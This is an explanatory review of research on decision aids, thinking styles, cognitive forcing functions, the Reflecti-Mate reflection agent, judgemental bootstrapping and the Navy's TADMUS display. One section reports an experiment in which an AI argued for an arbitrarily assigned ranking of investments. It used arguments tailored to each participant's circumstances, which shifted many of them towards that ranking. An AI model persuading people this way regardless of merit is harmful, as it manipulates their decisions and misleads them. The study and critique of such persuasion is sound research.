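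Ruth could use any of the three methods. With a linear weighted sum, she would score each job on pay, friends and commuting, multiply each score by that item's importance, and add up the results. A fuzzy version would accept vague answers, such as "fairly important", instead of exact numbers. With the analytic hierarchy process, she would compare the items two at a time, for instance by saying how much more friends matter to her than pay, and the program would calculate the weights.

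The link between the students' thinking styles and their acceptance of a model varied from model to model. Their willingness to use a model depended heavily on whether they liked it and thought it useful. Finding a model easy to use made it seem more useful but had no direct effect on their willingness to use it. These results matter to designers because an aid can only help if people use it. But the students only reported what they would be willing to use, and people may well prefer an aid that confirms their first impression.

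### Sauter's proposal for intuitive managers

Most early proposals gave little detail about what an aid for an intuitive person should contain, but Sauter's *Intuitive Decision-Making* (1999) was more specific. Sauter argues that managers develop intuition much as chess players do, by meeting the same kinds of situation until they recognise them, but that many no longer stay with one company or product long enough for that. Sauter therefore recommends software that lets managers gain experience second-hand by browsing the company's records over time. The software should also keep a private record of each manager's past decisions and their results, and save the steps that led to a hunch, because people quickly forget hunches.

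Sauter also wanted software to draw graphs that prompt new ideas. In one example, a statistical analysis shows that the cost of maintaining machines rises with their age. A graph of the same figures shows costs dropping when the machines reach middle age and then rising steeply, perhaps because they need extensive rebuilding. A manager who sees the graph will want to know why costs drop, but might never notice the drop from the figures alone. In another example, a program searching credit card records found that thieves test stolen cards with tiny purchases, such as $1 at a petrol pump. Investigators had mostly been looking for large, unusual purchases.

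These examples are good arguments for graphs and for searching data, but they don't support giving different aids to different people, because an analytical manager would benefit from graphs and searches too. The dip in the maintenance graph could also be chance if it comes from only a few machines. Sauter sensibly wants managers to test their hunches with statistics, but a manager who got the hunch from the graph has to test it on other machines, because the data behind the hunch will tend to confirm it.

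Reading old sales figures also differs from experience because the manager sees each outcome straight away, whereas a fire commander at work has to guess it first. A designer could improve on Sauter's proposal by hiding each outcome until the manager has predicted it.

Much of the software Sauter describes would work against an intuitive manager's habits. It would question hasty conclusions, bring up overlooked facts, and do tedious calculations the manager might skip. This approach matches the side of the 1983 debate that wanted systems to supply what managers lack. Sauter gives examples of useful features but doesn't report a trial in which managers used such a system, let alone one that compared intuitive managers with others.

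### Attempts to revive the research

By 2012, research on fitting decision aids to users' thinking styles had fallen out of fashion. Huang, Yen and Hung (2012), in *Research issues of internet-integrated cognitive style*, blamed the lack of usable results but thought the internet had improved the prospects for such research. They reasoned that more people now made decisions online, so there was more to gain, that the settings in which they decided had become more uniform and easier to define, and that the software recorded what people did.

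An online shop doesn't need to ask customers whether they are analytical, because it can see whether they open the comparison table. It can also show different pages to thousands of customers at random, which would give researchers enough people to detect whether each style does better with a different page. But a shop usually measures what customers buy, and they may buy more from a page that suits their style without choosing any better. There is also some evidence that style is the wrong trait to look at, since McElroy, Hendrickson and colleagues (2007) found in *Dispositional factors in internet use* that personality helped to predict how people used the internet and cognitive style didn't.

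### An AI adviser that copies the user's manner

A chatbot can easily be lively with one person and dry with another. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested whether this affects decisions. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three real drug companies as long-term investments. They hid the companies' names and gave arguments for and against each. The participants then discussed their rankings with an AI and ranked the companies again.

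The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. They rotated through all six possible orders, so the AI's ranking did not depend on the companies' merits.

For half of the participants, the AI adapted the length, punctuation and tone of its replies to their answers on a personality questionnaire. With an extravert, it was energetic and used exclamation marks and emojis. The other half got a flat, plain manner. For half of each group, the AI also tied its arguments to the participants' circumstances and values, mentioning details such as their work, age or income. This produced four groups of 60.

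| Participants who changed their ranking | Plain manner | Manner fitted to personality |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments not tailored | 16 of 60 (27%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Arguments tailored to circumstances | 33 of 60 (55%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |

Tailored arguments clearly made a difference, since 59% of the people who heard them changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the rest. Among people who got the fitted manner, 53% changed their ranking, compared with 41% of the others. That difference would be just statistically significant on its own, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests.

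Rahman and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI's ranking. Before and after the conversation, they added up how many places each company was from its position in the AI's ranking, giving a total from 0 (full agreement) to 4 (greatest disagreement). People who heard tailored arguments moved 1.48 places closer on average, against 0.98 for the others. People moved 1.22 places closer with the fitted manner and 1.25 with the plain manner. So although the fitted manner may have unsettled some people's rankings, it didn't draw them towards the AI's. It also had no detectable effect on how correct, likeable or trustworthy people found the AI.

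The experiment may have understated the effect of fitting the AI's manner to the user, because participants barely noticed the fitting. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the AI's manner matched their own at 5.23 when it was fitted and 4.72 when it wasn't. By comparison, tailoring the arguments raised participants' rating of how well they fit their circumstances from 3.39 to 5.57.

Even a larger effect would not have shown a crossover, where each personality type responds better to its own chatbot than to the other type's. The researchers compared a fitted manner with a plain one and never gave introverts the extraverts' chatbot. If extraverts had responded strongly to an energetic AI, introverts might have too. Personality also differs from thinking style, and an extravert can prefer careful analysis.

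The researchers also did not measure whether anyone decided better. No ranking was correct, and the ranking the AI defended was picked by rotation, so moving towards it was no improvement. The AI might tell a participant who valued stability that this was a reason to put the first company on top, or the third, depending on the ranking it had to defend. An AI that knew about Ruth's friends and her rent could make an equally personal case for taking the job or for refusing it.

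A better test would use decisions with known outcomes and have the AI give good advice to some people and bad advice to others, in a style fitted either to them or to someone else. Researchers could then count how often people took the good advice and rejected the bad. If people accepted both kinds of advice more often when the style was fitted to them, the fitting would have made the AI more persuasive without making people better at judging its advice.

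## User studies of AI aids for reflection

Some designers have tried to make people think before they accept an AI's advice, rather than adapting the AI's manner to its users. They use "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine and aviation for steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a rule that a doctor must name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first.

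### Making people think before they take advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing functions on 199 people online. They looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. The researchers made it miss the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals and recommend replacing one already low in carbohydrate.

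Each participant worked under two of the study's conditions. In some conditions, people had no AI, and in others they saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing conditions, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose a swap themselves and then decide whether to change it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
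| Found the ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. None of the three designs did reliably better than the others, so the experiment isn't evidence that making people decide first works better than making them wait.

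Overall, people did about equally well with and without forcing. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made people less willing to take bad advice, but also a little less willing to take good advice.

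On these figures, forcing gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses five when it is right, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. The more accurate the AI, the more often forcing delays people without improving their decisions. The delay may still be worthwhile where errors are rare but disastrous. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, for instance when the AI is unsure.

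### Who gains from having to think

Buçinca and colleagues also gave participants four questions from the need for cognition scale and split them at the middle score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who like to think, and warned that it could widen the gap between them and others.

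The evidence that people who enjoy thinking benefit more is weaker than it sounds. Both halves of the participants improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% for the rest. The researchers also analysed the halves separately, and a gain can be statistically significant in one half but not the other even when the two gains are similar in size. Another experiment, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, did find that people high in need for cognition benefited more from AI explanations. It tested partial explanations, which left users to work out the rest. These reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

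Neither half of the participants did better with immediate advice when the AI was wrong, so the results don't show the crossover required to support the matching claim. Buçinca and colleagues suggested that people who don't enjoy thinking might benefit from stricter forcing, but didn't test this.

People who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice and trusted the AI less when using them. The other participants rated both about the same. Perhaps the people who enjoy thinking had noticed more of the AI's mistakes. Overall, participants did best when the AI was wrong in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings would tend to choose the worse design. One person interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to accept the extra effort more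 readily than consumers, who tend to abandon systems that demand it.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch among 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before writing, the AI listed the steps it would take. One group identified the assumptions behind this plan, another said what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work feel harder, but people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Doing both exercises may have been worse than doing one.

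de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested such prompts in single sessions. People might learn to question an AI without prompting, or they might learn to click through the prompts without reading them.

### Answering before ChatGPT does

*Thinking Twice* used ChatGPT to test the most common forcing function, which is having people decide first. Its 130 participants attempted the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let you switch. Switching wins two times in three, though most people think it makes no difference.

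Fifty people had no help. Another 41 could consult ChatGPT from the start by clicking any of three prepared prompts for each problem. The remaining 39 first answered alone and then saw the same problem again with ChatGPT available. They could skip the first attempt, but almost nobody did.

| Group | Right answers | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 33 of 100 (33%) | n/a |
| ChatGPT from the start | 40 of 82 (49%) | 26 |
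| Answering first, before ChatGPT | 30 of 78 (38%) | n/a |
| Answering first, after ChatGPT | 52 of 78 (67%) | 52 |

Both groups had the same ChatGPT answers available, so comparing them can show whether deciding first helps. The gap was 18 points, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 34, so the benefit could be large or tiny. The researchers dropped 17 people whose accounts of using ChatGPT didn't match the record of their prompts. Most of these people probably came from the two groups that had ChatGPT, which may have made those groups less comparable.

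ChatGPT's answers were always right in this experiment, so anything that made people read them would raise the score. People who answered first used twice as many prompts, which may fully explain their higher scores. In Buçinca's experiment, forcing helped by making people follow the AI less, whereas here it helped by making them consult it more. Both results make sense if people who already have an answer compare it with the AI's, but neither experiment recorded such comparisons. People may also have taken seeing a problem a second time as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

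Even in the best group, a third of the final answers were wrong, although people could see the right one with a single click. Many evidently felt no need to check. De Neys's model would predict this for someone like Tom, whose wrong intuition is so strong that he has little doubt about it.

### What doctors do with pieces of AI information

In these experiments the AI gives an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between these two steps when doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors treat it with fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and, later, drugs that remove excess fluid. Guidelines leave much of this to their judgement, and hospitals haven't adopted the AI systems that recommend treatments.

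The researchers built seven displays from eight kinds of information, which they call reasoning cues. Some cues gave the patient's risk, some showed what was unusual about the case, and others showed what doctors had done for similar patients or recommended a plan. To produce the cues, a program searched a large database of intensive care records for the 100 patients most like the current one. Then 25 doctors, near the end of their specialist training, thought aloud while they chose treatments for four real past patients. Each doctor had a different display for each of three patients and no AI for the fourth.

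Mentioning an option could influence the doctors. In the case of a man in his seventies with too much fluid in his body, 19 doctors saw a display that mentioned drugs to remove fluid. Twelve of them considered giving the drugs, and nine gave them. Of the six doctors who had no AI, one considered it. If the display had no effect, a gap at least this large in that direction would still arise by chance about 6% of the time in groups this small, but the effect is plausible. One doctor said that without the display, the idea wouldn't have come up unless the patient's breathing had got worse.

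Other information made the doctors investigate. For a woman in her sixties, one display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids. According to her notes, a recent scan had shown no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag spent extra time on the contradiction, decided that her heart could cope with more fluid and gave it, even though the flag seemed to be a reason to give less. None of the six doctors who saw no AI gave her more than a litre. A display of how a patient was typical had no visible effect on any of the doctors.

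The researchers identified eleven such patterns of influence, including second-guessing a plan that few colleagues had chosen and feeling more confident because the AI agreed. They usefully point out that a display can affect reasoning even when the doctor rejects its advice. But they didn't test whether any display led to better treatment, so the doctors who gave more fluid may have helped or harmed the patient. Thinking aloud may also have made the doctors deliberate more than they would on a busy ward.

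Several doctors wanted the AI to interrupt their habits of thought, but only after they had formed a view. One said, "I still want to look through first myself." This is a good reason to show the AI's flags only after doctors have looked for themselves. That way, they can use their trained recognition before the AI directs their attention elsewhere, then use the flags to check their first impression.

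### How Reflecti-Mate chooses its questions

Ruth's decision about the job is different, because no AI has the right answer for her to accept or reject. Tarvirdians and colleagues built their agent, Reflecti-Mate, for decisions like hers. It only asks questions and gives no advice.

They built it partly because of an earlier study. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) asked 40 adults to write about a big decision, such as whether to have children or move to another city. Three people then sorted the thoughts into seven categories, including feelings, beliefs, difficulties, past experience and other people's perspectives. On average, participants covered about three of the seven, and most gave reasons or details for fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet they rated their own reflection at about 3.9 out of 5 for breadth and 4.0 for depth.

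The researchers concluded that people overrate how broadly and deeply they reflect. This may be true, but the participants' self-ratings and the coders' categories aren't on the same scale. Someone who had considered money, schools and her husband's wishes could fairly say that she had covered many factors, even if the coders put nearly everything she wrote under "belief". People also think about things they don't write down, especially in an online study that took about 15 minutes.

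Reflecti-Mate uses simpler categories. A user first writes down their thoughts about a decision without help. A language model then splits the text into thoughts and puts each into one of four categories:

- internal, for feelings and personal values
- external, for facts, practical constraints and other people's wishes
- experiential, for past experience, the user's own or someone else's
- other, for anything else

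The program also counts elaborations, which are reasons or details that support a thought rather than adding a new one. From these counts it calculates four numbers:

depth of a thought = 1 + its number of elaborations

breadth of a category = number of thoughts in it

fixation on a category = sum of the depths of its thoughts

average depth of a category = fixation ÷ breadth (or 0 if the category is empty)

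Suppose Ruth writes that the new job pays more, and adds that she could save and clear her loan sooner. She writes that rents are higher there and gives a typical figure. She also writes that the commute would be shorter and that she dreads going. She has listed three external thoughts, with two, one and no elaborations respectively, and one internal thought with no elaboration. She doesn't mention her lonely winter.

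| Category | Depth of each thought | Breadth | Fixation | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Internal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiential | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each turn, the agent asks about something new with probability ε and otherwise follows up on something the user has already said. A new question comes from the category with the lowest fixation score, which for Ruth is experiential. The agent picks the question from a short prepared list, and might ask Ruth about her own experiences related to the move. If she answers with two memories, the lonely winter and a friend who moved and loved it, the experiential score rises to 2. The internal category, where she has shared only one thought, then has the lowest score, so the next new question will be about her feelings.

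To choose a follow-up, the agent looks for thoughts with little elaboration in categories with a low average depth. Here it would choose Ruth's dread, and the language model might ask, "What is it about going that you dread?" The agent also tries not to repeat itself or jump between categories, and it becomes less likely to pursue a thought if the user had little to add last time.

The scoring treats uneven attention as a problem, though a single sentence can rightly decide the matter. If Ruth wrote only "My mother is ill and I won't leave her", that thought would have a depth of 1, however much it mattered, and the agent would turn to whatever she had left out. The scores measure how much she has written about each kind of consideration, which is a poor guide to its importance.

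### What 128 people said and wrote

Tarvirdians and colleagues tested Reflecti-Mate on 128 people who were facing a real decision, such as buying a home, changing jobs or ending a relationship. Each person wrote down their thoughts alone and then had at least ten exchanges with an agent. Half used Reflecti-Mate, and the other half used an ordinary chatbot with the same language model and instructions to broaden and deepen their reflection, including by drawing on head, heart and gut. This chatbot had access to everything the user had written, but it didn't keep a profile or calculate scores.

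Afterwards, 72% of the Reflecti-Mate group agreed that its questions had helped them integrate head, heart and gut, compared with 44% of the chatbot group. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. Only 8% of the Reflecti-Mate group were neutral, compared with 36% of the chatbot group, so about a fifth of each group disagreed. Using Reflecti-Mate led people who would otherwise have been neutral to agree, but did not reduce the share who disagreed.

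The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. Reflecti-Mate's prepared questions are about "gut feelings" and what the user's heart wants, so someone who has just answered them is likely to agree that the agent asked about heart and gut, whether or not answering changed how they think.

The two groups gave similar ratings when asked whether the questions helped them elaborate, with 72% of the Reflecti-Mate group and 79% of the chatbot group agreeing. Reflecti-Mate's follow-up questions and depth scores therefore gave it no detectable advantage on this measure. Ten people across the two groups complained that they had wanted advice as well as questions.

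The researchers also used a standard dictionary program to count types of words in what people wrote to the agents. They treated words expressing insight, cause, doubt or a gap between how things are and how they should be as signs of cognitive processing. They classed words for positive and negative feelings as emotional, and past-tense verbs and words about seeing, hearing and feeling as intuitive.

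| Kind of word | Reflecti-Mate group compared with chatbot group, in standard deviations | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.51 lower | 0.16 to 0.86 lower |
| Emotional | 0.35 higher | about 0 to 0.70 higher |
| Intuitive | 0.24 higher | 0.11 lower to 0.59 higher |

Only the difference in cognitive words is clearly reliable on its own. It arose because people who talked to the ordinary chatbot used more cognitive words than they had when writing alone, while the Reflecti-Mate group used about as many as before. So the ordinary chatbot seems mostly to have got people to analyse, even though its instructions mentioned heart and gut.

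### What the word counts can show

Tarvirdians and colleagues accept that word counts are a weak measure of the kind of thinking someone is doing. Suppose Ruth writes, "Last time I moved, I spent £300 on the van and earned it back by March." She is calculating, but her past-tense verbs count as signs of intuition. If she writes, "I just know it would be a mistake," she is reporting a hunch, but "know" is the sort of word that counts as insight, and so as cognitive processing.

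The agent's questions also largely determine the words people use, since anyone asked about past experience will use the past tense and anyone asked about their emotions will name some. The results confirm that people answered the questions, but not that they went on to weigh their feelings against the facts, which is what the researchers mean by integration.

The experiment also doesn't show that the scoring system made the difference. Reflecti-Mate differed from the chatbot both in tracking the user's thoughts and in using prepared questions that three researchers had checked. The researchers conclude that instructions alone can't replace a running profile of the user, but a chatbot asking the same prepared questions in random order might have done as well. Giving a third group the prepared questions without the profile would have tested this. The language model was also fairly small, with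 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have followed the original instructions better.

Most importantly, the researchers didn't measure whether anyone decided better, and participants didn't have to make a decision. That is understandable, since nobody can tell in one session whether buying a house was wise. But the 72% measures only satisfaction, which was a poor guide to performance in Buçinca's experiment, where the answers could be checked.

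### Did it preserve people's own style?

Tarvirdians and colleagues also claim that Reflecti-Mate preserved each person's dominant way of reasoning, while the chatbot pushed everyone towards analysis. To test this, they used a program to sort people into three groups by the words in their first, unaided text. In that text, 24 people used many intuitive words, 31 used many emotional words and 73 used few of any kind.

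The study's own figures fit the claim poorly, because among people who started with many intuitive or emotional words, use of those words fell at least as much with Reflecti-Mate as with the chatbot. For those who started with many intuitive words, the drop was 1.60 standard deviations with the chatbot and 1.86 with Reflecti-Mate. For those who started with many emotional words, it was 1.14 with either agent.

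The researchers claim that these words remained the most prominent of the three kinds after people talked to Reflecti-Mate. This is possible, because the largest of three scores can shrink and still be the largest, but it is a weak sense of "preserved". If changes varied about as much from person to person with both agents, the intuitive group's score fell from 0.91 above the average for all participants to roughly zero, and the emotional group's fell from 1.25 above it to about 0.1. Little of either group's original leaning would be left.

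Much of the fall may have nothing to do with either agent. Suppose someone writes her first text just after an argument with her boss. It will be full of emotional words, so the program will put her in the emotional group. Her next text will probably contain fewer, whichever agent she talks to. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time, because the first score was partly luck.

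Regression to the mean makes low scores tend to rise and high scores tend to fall when they are measured again. This fits much of the pattern that the researchers credit to Reflecti-Mate, in which people used more of the kinds of words they had used little and fewer of the kind they had used most. A better test would have included people who kept writing without an agent. Another would have used half of each person's first text to sort people and the other half to measure their starting point.

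Comparing the two agents is safer, because regression to the mean should affect both about equally. The chatbot raised the use of cognitive words in all three groups, while Reflecti-Mate hardly changed it in any. This supports the claim that Reflecti-Mate didn't push people towards analytical language, but not the further claim that it kept their style intact, especially as each of the two smaller groups had only about 12 to 16 people per agent.

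The groups may not reflect decision styles, because the researchers sorted people by one text about one decision. Pachur and Spaar found that a person's style differs between kinds of decision, so someone who writes emotionally about a divorce might write about a mortgage in terms of figures.

### Asking people why their thinking is lopsided

A few months after Reflecti-Mate, its designers tested its main assumption, that a low score in a category means the user has neglected it. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) had 62 people use a version that paused before each change of subject. It showed the user the pattern it had detected, such as writing mostly about feelings, then prompted them to say whether they recognised it, why they thought it had arisen and what they wanted to explore next.

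This happened 232 times. Users recognised the pattern in 89% of cases, but gave very different reasons for it:

| Reason | Share of the 232 moments |
|---|---|
| They had chosen to concentrate on what mattered most | 27.6% |
| They saw a personal tendency behind it, such as rationalising bad feelings | 19.8% |
| An emotion or need was driving it | 13.8% |
| The decision itself called for it, such as needing money for bills | 11.2% |
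| It was how they usually think | 8.6% |
| They didn't know | 6.9% |
| Other reasons, including that the agent was wrong | 12.1% |

In one set of 19 moments with similar scores, the users' explanations fell into eight of the study's nine categories, but the original agent would have treated all 19 alike. In more than a quarter of the 232 moments, users said their focus was deliberate, so redirecting them would have meant questioning a choice they had already made. The researchers acknowledge that users may have made up a reason when asked.

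Few people attributed the pattern to how they usually think. Some who described a personal tendency may have meant the same thing, but a lopsided page of notes is still weak evidence of a thinking style. An aid that inferred Ruth's style from her four thoughts about the job would probably be picking up something else, such as the rents she had just been looking at.

In 45% of cases, users chose the direction that the agent would have chosen. When they continued the conversation, 74% of their choices moved away from the category they had written most about. The researchers take this as a sign that people will broaden their thinking once they see the pattern. However, if all three categories were offered each time, a person choosing at random would have moved away about 67% of the time, so the agent's observation may have had only a small effect.

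The study can't show whether asking people works better than redirecting them silently, because everyone got the version that asked. But asking has a clear advantage when the user knows something the agent doesn't. If Ruth says she left out her last move because the circumstances were completely different, the agent can drop the subject after one question.

### Supporting intuition, or deliberating about it

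Reflecti-Mate asks about feelings and experience, but it gets people to deliberate about them. It follows up by asking for reasons and details, and its scores rise as people supply them. Its formula gives a hunch that the user can't explain the lowest possible depth score, which marks the hunch as underdeveloped. But a judgement is intuitive partly because the person has no steps to report. A fire commander who suddenly felt that a building was unsafe would score 1, and the agent would ask him to elaborate.

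For an expert in a valid environment, this could replace a good judgement with one based on whatever reasons are easiest to put into words. Wilson and Schooler's jam tasters may have had that problem. Reflecti-Mate pursues a thought less when the user has little to add, which would limit the damage, but a user could still invent a plausible reason on the first try.

Ruth isn't an expert on moving, so she has more to gain from being asked. If the agent's question about past experience reminds her of the lonely winter, she can ask herself whether it would happen again. Perhaps she moved in November last time and knew nobody, but this time she has a cousin nearby. She then has a reason to trust the dread less, which her table couldn't have given her. Or she may decide that the winter isn't the cause, and still not know why she dreads going.

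Researchers could test whether talking to the agent leaves people more satisfied with their choices. A few hundred people would rate their feelings about a decision at the start and their satisfaction a year after making it, and only half of them would talk to the agent. Those who did would also rate their feelings right after the conversation, which would show whether feelings predict later satisfaction better before or after people have explained themselves.

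## Systems built on experts' intuitive judgement

Reflecti-Mate prompts people to explain their hunches, but experts often can't explain theirs. Some designers therefore use experts' judgements, without asking for reasons, to make predictions, arrange a display or warn colleagues.

### A formula that imitates the expert

In judgemental bootstrapping, researchers fit a simple formula to an expert's past judgements and use the formula in the expert's place. Unlike the formulas in Meehl's and Grove's reviews, this formula needs only the expert's judgements and the cues the expert saw, so it also works where nobody has recorded the outcomes.

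Suppose Halima buys second-hand vans for a delivery firm and estimates each van's repair costs over the next year from its age and mileage. She judges the first and last vans below when she is gloomy, just after one of the firm's vans has broken down, and the other two after a good week.

| Van | Halima's estimate | Formula's estimate | Actual repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, low mileage | £300 | £200 | £250 |
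| Older, low mileage | £400 | £500 | £550 |
| Newer, high mileage | £600 | £700 | £700 |
| Older, high mileage | £1,100 | £1,000 | £900 |

Her estimates average £750 for the older vans and £450 for the newer ones, so in effect she adds £300 for age. In the same way, she adds £500 for high mileage. With a starting figure that makes the formula's average equal to hers, the result is

repair cost = £200 + £300 if the van is older + £500 if its mileage is high

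Halima is wrong by £125 on average and the formula by £50, although nobody used the repair bills to build the formula. Each average used in the formula includes one van from the gloomy day and one from the good week, so the effects of her mood cancel out.

But the formula also loses any skill that a simple sum can't capture. Perhaps age and heavy use together do more damage than their separate effects added up, and Halima's high estimate for the last van reflected this. If its repairs had cost £1,200, she would have been wrong by £100 and the formula by £200.

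Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested which effect is larger. He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Clinicians at the time believed that this diagnosis depended on complicated combinations of scores, so the task should have been difficult for a formula that only adds up weighted scores.

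For 25 of the 29 clinicians (86%), the formula nevertheless agreed with the diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. The advantage was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians. It mostly persisted when Goldberg built the formulas from some patients and tested them on others. Even when built from only 86 patients, the formula did better than its clinician 72% of the time.

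Goldberg explained the result with an equation that Hammond's group had developed:

accuracy of the formula = G × E

accuracy of the expert = G × E × S + N

G measures how well the expert's weights match the best weights, and E measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the truth. S measures how closely the expert's judgements follow the expert's own formula, and N is the accuracy that comes from skill the formula can't capture. In Goldberg's data G was 0.68, E was 0.46 and S was 0.77. The typical clinician lost about 0.07 in accuracy by departing from his own formula and regained between 0.04 and 0.05 through N. The clinicians had some skill in reading combinations of scores, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

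Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35, because one person's lapses tend to cancel another's. But all 29 have to rate every patient, whereas using a clinician's formula frees that clinician for other work.

### How much of the expert is in the formula

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a reason to doubt that bootstrapping distils an expert's intuition and discards the lapses. For each of several tasks, he and a colleague built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The figures below are average correlations with the true values.

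| What people predicted | People | Formulas fitted to them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' marks, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' marks, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
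| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The formulas fitted to people's judgements clearly beat random weights only in the last task, and equal weights beat the fitted formulas in every task. So most of the gain seems to come from adding up the right cues in the same way each time, and little from the weights people give them.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing and observing cues but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each sample and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did.

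One published study seemed to be an exception. Forty-three bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the firms on average, against 72% for the formulas fitted to their judgements. Goldberg rescaled the ratios, some of which had extreme values, and reanalysed the data. This time, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers whose judgements they were fitted to. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the right prediction for 80% of the firms, so the officers would have done better to ignore the other four ratios.

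In these studies, people usually judged from the same numbers that went into the formula. A bank manager who meets a firm's owner may notice something those numbers don't cover, and a formula fitted to the manager's decisions would treat the effect of that observation as inconsistency. Ruth could rate 20 invented job offers that differ in pay, rent and distance from friends, and a program could work out how much weight she gives each factor. She might learn that she cares less about pay than she thought. But the formula wouldn't reflect her dread unless that dread varied with pay, rent or distance.

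### A display for naval officers

The US Navy wanted a system that would help its experts recognise what was happening but leave the decisions to them. The captain of the USS Stark had decided that an approaching aircraft was harmless, and members of his crew died when it attacked. Later, in 1988, the captain of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing everyone aboard. In response, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

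Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain the thinking behind the programme's display. Earlier military aids mostly calculated which option was best. But experienced officers short of time tend to recognise a situation and recall what to do, as Klein's fire commanders did. The designers expected officers to make fewer mistakes with a display that supported the strategies they already used.

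An officer with complete information would use about a dozen facts to decide whether an aircraft was a threat, and many of these facts are ambiguous. Officers usually regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, but many fly in between. An aircraft's behaviour over the past few minutes is often more informative than its present height. With the Navy's existing displays, officers had to remember this behaviour for several aircraft at once. In tests, even experienced officers confused aircraft number 7003 with 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending.

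The new display therefore plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, along with the ranges at which it could attack the ship and the ship could attack it. An officer could see the whole flight path at a glance. Another panel showed the standard responses on a timeline. A third supported deliberation by listing the evidence for and against the current assessment of the aircraft and the assumptions behind that assessment.

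Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested an early version of the system with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team worked through two peacekeeping scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added. At set times the researchers asked the officers which aircraft and ships mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, officers identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They also took significantly more of the required defensive actions in time, but issued about the same number of warnings.

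This is decent evidence that the display helped, since each team was compared with itself. It is weaker evidence that the display helped by supporting recognition, because Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the panels separately and the display also reduced how much the officers had to remember. The teams exchanged less sensor data by voice when they had the display, as one would expect if they no longer needed to ask one another for figures. The researchers also do not report how many harmless aircraft the teams attacked, although that mistake had led to the programme.
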